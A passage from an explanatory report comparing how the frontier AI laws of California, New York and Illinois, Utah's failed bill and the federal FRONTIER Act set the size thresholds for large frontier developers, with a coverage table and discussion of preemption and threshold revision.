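So far, lawmakers have copied California's revenue test more readily than they have adopted a test based on research spending. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, unlike the California and New York laws, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits.

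The bill's engrossed text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats SB 53's size test almost word for word. It uses the same $500 million, the same preceding calendar year and the same rule on affiliates, with no spending alternative. The differences lie in the provisions around the test:

- A frontier developer is a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. California's definition covers anyone who "has trained" one. Read literally, the Illinois wording might release a company that has stopped training such models.
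- A company that newly qualifies as large has at least 90 days before the audit requirement applies to it. SB 53 has no grace period for any of its duties.
- There is no exemption for academic research. The definition of "person" has the same reference to nongovernmental organizations as New York's, so the University of Illinois is presumably outside the act, but the privately run University of Chicago would be in the upper tier if it trained a frontier model.

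Illinois's audit requirement makes the revenue threshold more important. In California, a company that crosses the threshold must produce a framework and some reports, most of which it writes itself. In Illinois, it will also have to give an outside auditor access to unredacted documents. But a company that wrongly believes its revenue is below the threshold wouldn't hire an auditor, so an audit wouldn't reveal the mistake.

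A Utah bill, HB 286, used similar thresholds. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

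CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. That helps explain why the $500 million test has spread, since a legislature that copies it gets a definition that major developers have already accepted elsewhere. Illinois's audit requirement, signed into law in July 2026, is a partial exception.

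### The federal bill's combined test

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors later split the 269-page draft into separate bills. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. A developer's duties under the bill depend on its size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

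The FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but not the $500 million revenue threshold. A July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes two upper tiers, both of which count affiliates and cover the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has gross revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Licensed outside organizations would assess the safety frameworks of very large developers.

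A developer has to meet both figures, but only one under Anthropic's test. The table compares the tests for developers that have each trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It assumes that their finances have not changed for three years, that all their revenue comes from AI, and that they have no affiliates.

| Annual revenue | Annual spending on AI development | SB 53 upper tier | Anthropic's 2026 test | FRONTIER Act, large tier |
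|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | No | No | No |
| None | $1.5 billion | No | Yes | No |
| $60 million | $400 million | No | No | Yes |
| $300 million | $1.2 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| $600 million | $200 million | Yes | Yes | No |

The 36-month period helps with the third developer, which never spends $1 billion in a year but spends $1.2 billion over three years. A laboratory like SSI would stay out of the upper tiers even if it spent all of its $8 billion, because it has no revenue. The federal bill therefore measures the resources of small companies better than SB 53 does but keeps the gap for companies that don't sell anything.

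The bill also answers the accounting objection. It counts money paid or incurred for AI development, training, security and evaluation, whether a company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Chips bought for $1.2 billion would count in full if the laboratory used them only for development, but if it also used them to serve customers, the dispute about how to divide the cost would remain.

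### Whether federal law overrides the state tests

No federal statute currently displaces the state laws. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the administration's other efforts against state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state rules. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to declare this. The Justice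 Department and xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in court, but Colorado replaced the law before a judge ruled on either case.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. According to Broadband Breakfast, Section 9(b) would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Disclosure and incident reporting make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It is unclear whether "new" would spare laws already in force. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office expected the proposal to federalize the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

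Trahan has since changed her position, and on 19 November she released a summary of a version that would make the federal rules a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in force. Ten days later, the full text was still unpublished, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

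The different size tests would make a floor hard to apply. California's law is more protective for the table's last developer, which has $600 million in revenue, and the federal bill is more protective for the developer with $60 million. A court could compare the two laws developer by developer, and each company would then follow whichever law put it in the higher tier. If the court compared the laws as a whole, it would have to decide which group of companies mattered more.

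Anthropic's framework takes a position close to Trahan's later one. It says Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the functions the federal law covers.

### How the lines can move

The Attorney General can no longer adjust SB 53's coverage by regulation, so only new legislation can change the act's thresholds. The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

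The act requires the department to take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards, and of advice from academics, industry and others. The department should prefer simple definitions that let developers find out early whether the act covers them and that outsiders can verify. The definition of a large frontier developer should apply to "well-resourced" companies.

These aims conflict. Revenue is a simple measure, and a developer knows roughly what it earned last year before it starts a new training run. But a company with $5 billion in the bank and no sales is well resourced, and the present definition leaves it in the lower tier. The department could recommend adding a spending condition for that reason alone, although outsiders would find spending harder to check than revenue, at least for private companies with customers.

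SB 53 directs the department to align its recommendations with a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's test, the department would have a reason to recommend it for California too, though it could object that the test excludes companies with $600 million in revenue and modest research budgets.

A recommendation changes the thresholds only if the Legislature passes a bill. California statutes normally take effect in the January after they pass, so a new threshold adopted in 2027 would apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to pass it as an urgency statute. A developer can raise several billion dollars and train a model before a new threshold takes effect. The delay has some value for companies, which can plan a training run without worrying that an official will change the rules halfway through.

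None of the three state laws adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation. California already had a model for doing so, since its consumer privacy law adjusts its revenue threshold every two years. At 3% inflation, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $372 million in today's money, so the laws will gradually cover smaller companies. An indexed threshold would have risen to about $672 million by then. The difference is minor in an industry where one company's revenue grew almost twelvefold in a year, but it could matter for a specialist developer with steady sales.

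In New York, DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act, has to keep any regulation within the statute. It could clarify what "control" means for affiliates or whether a developer should count the full price of sales through a cloud company. It couldn't replace the $500 million figure or add a spending condition, because the legislature wrote the definition into the act.

Illinois's review requirement is weaker than California's. The engrossed text requires the state's emergency management agency to include any recommended updates to the act in a yearly report, starting on 1 January 2029, but does not specifically require it to examine the size test. An earlier bill with the same title, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have required the state's technology department to review the definitions.

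Anthropic's framework recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year and suggests that rulemaking could help keep the details current. It would limit the agency's discretion in making rules, including through review by the courts. The framework also says that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case Anthropic would consider a threshold based on what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection would apply to that threshold, because a developer could do less testing to avoid the law.
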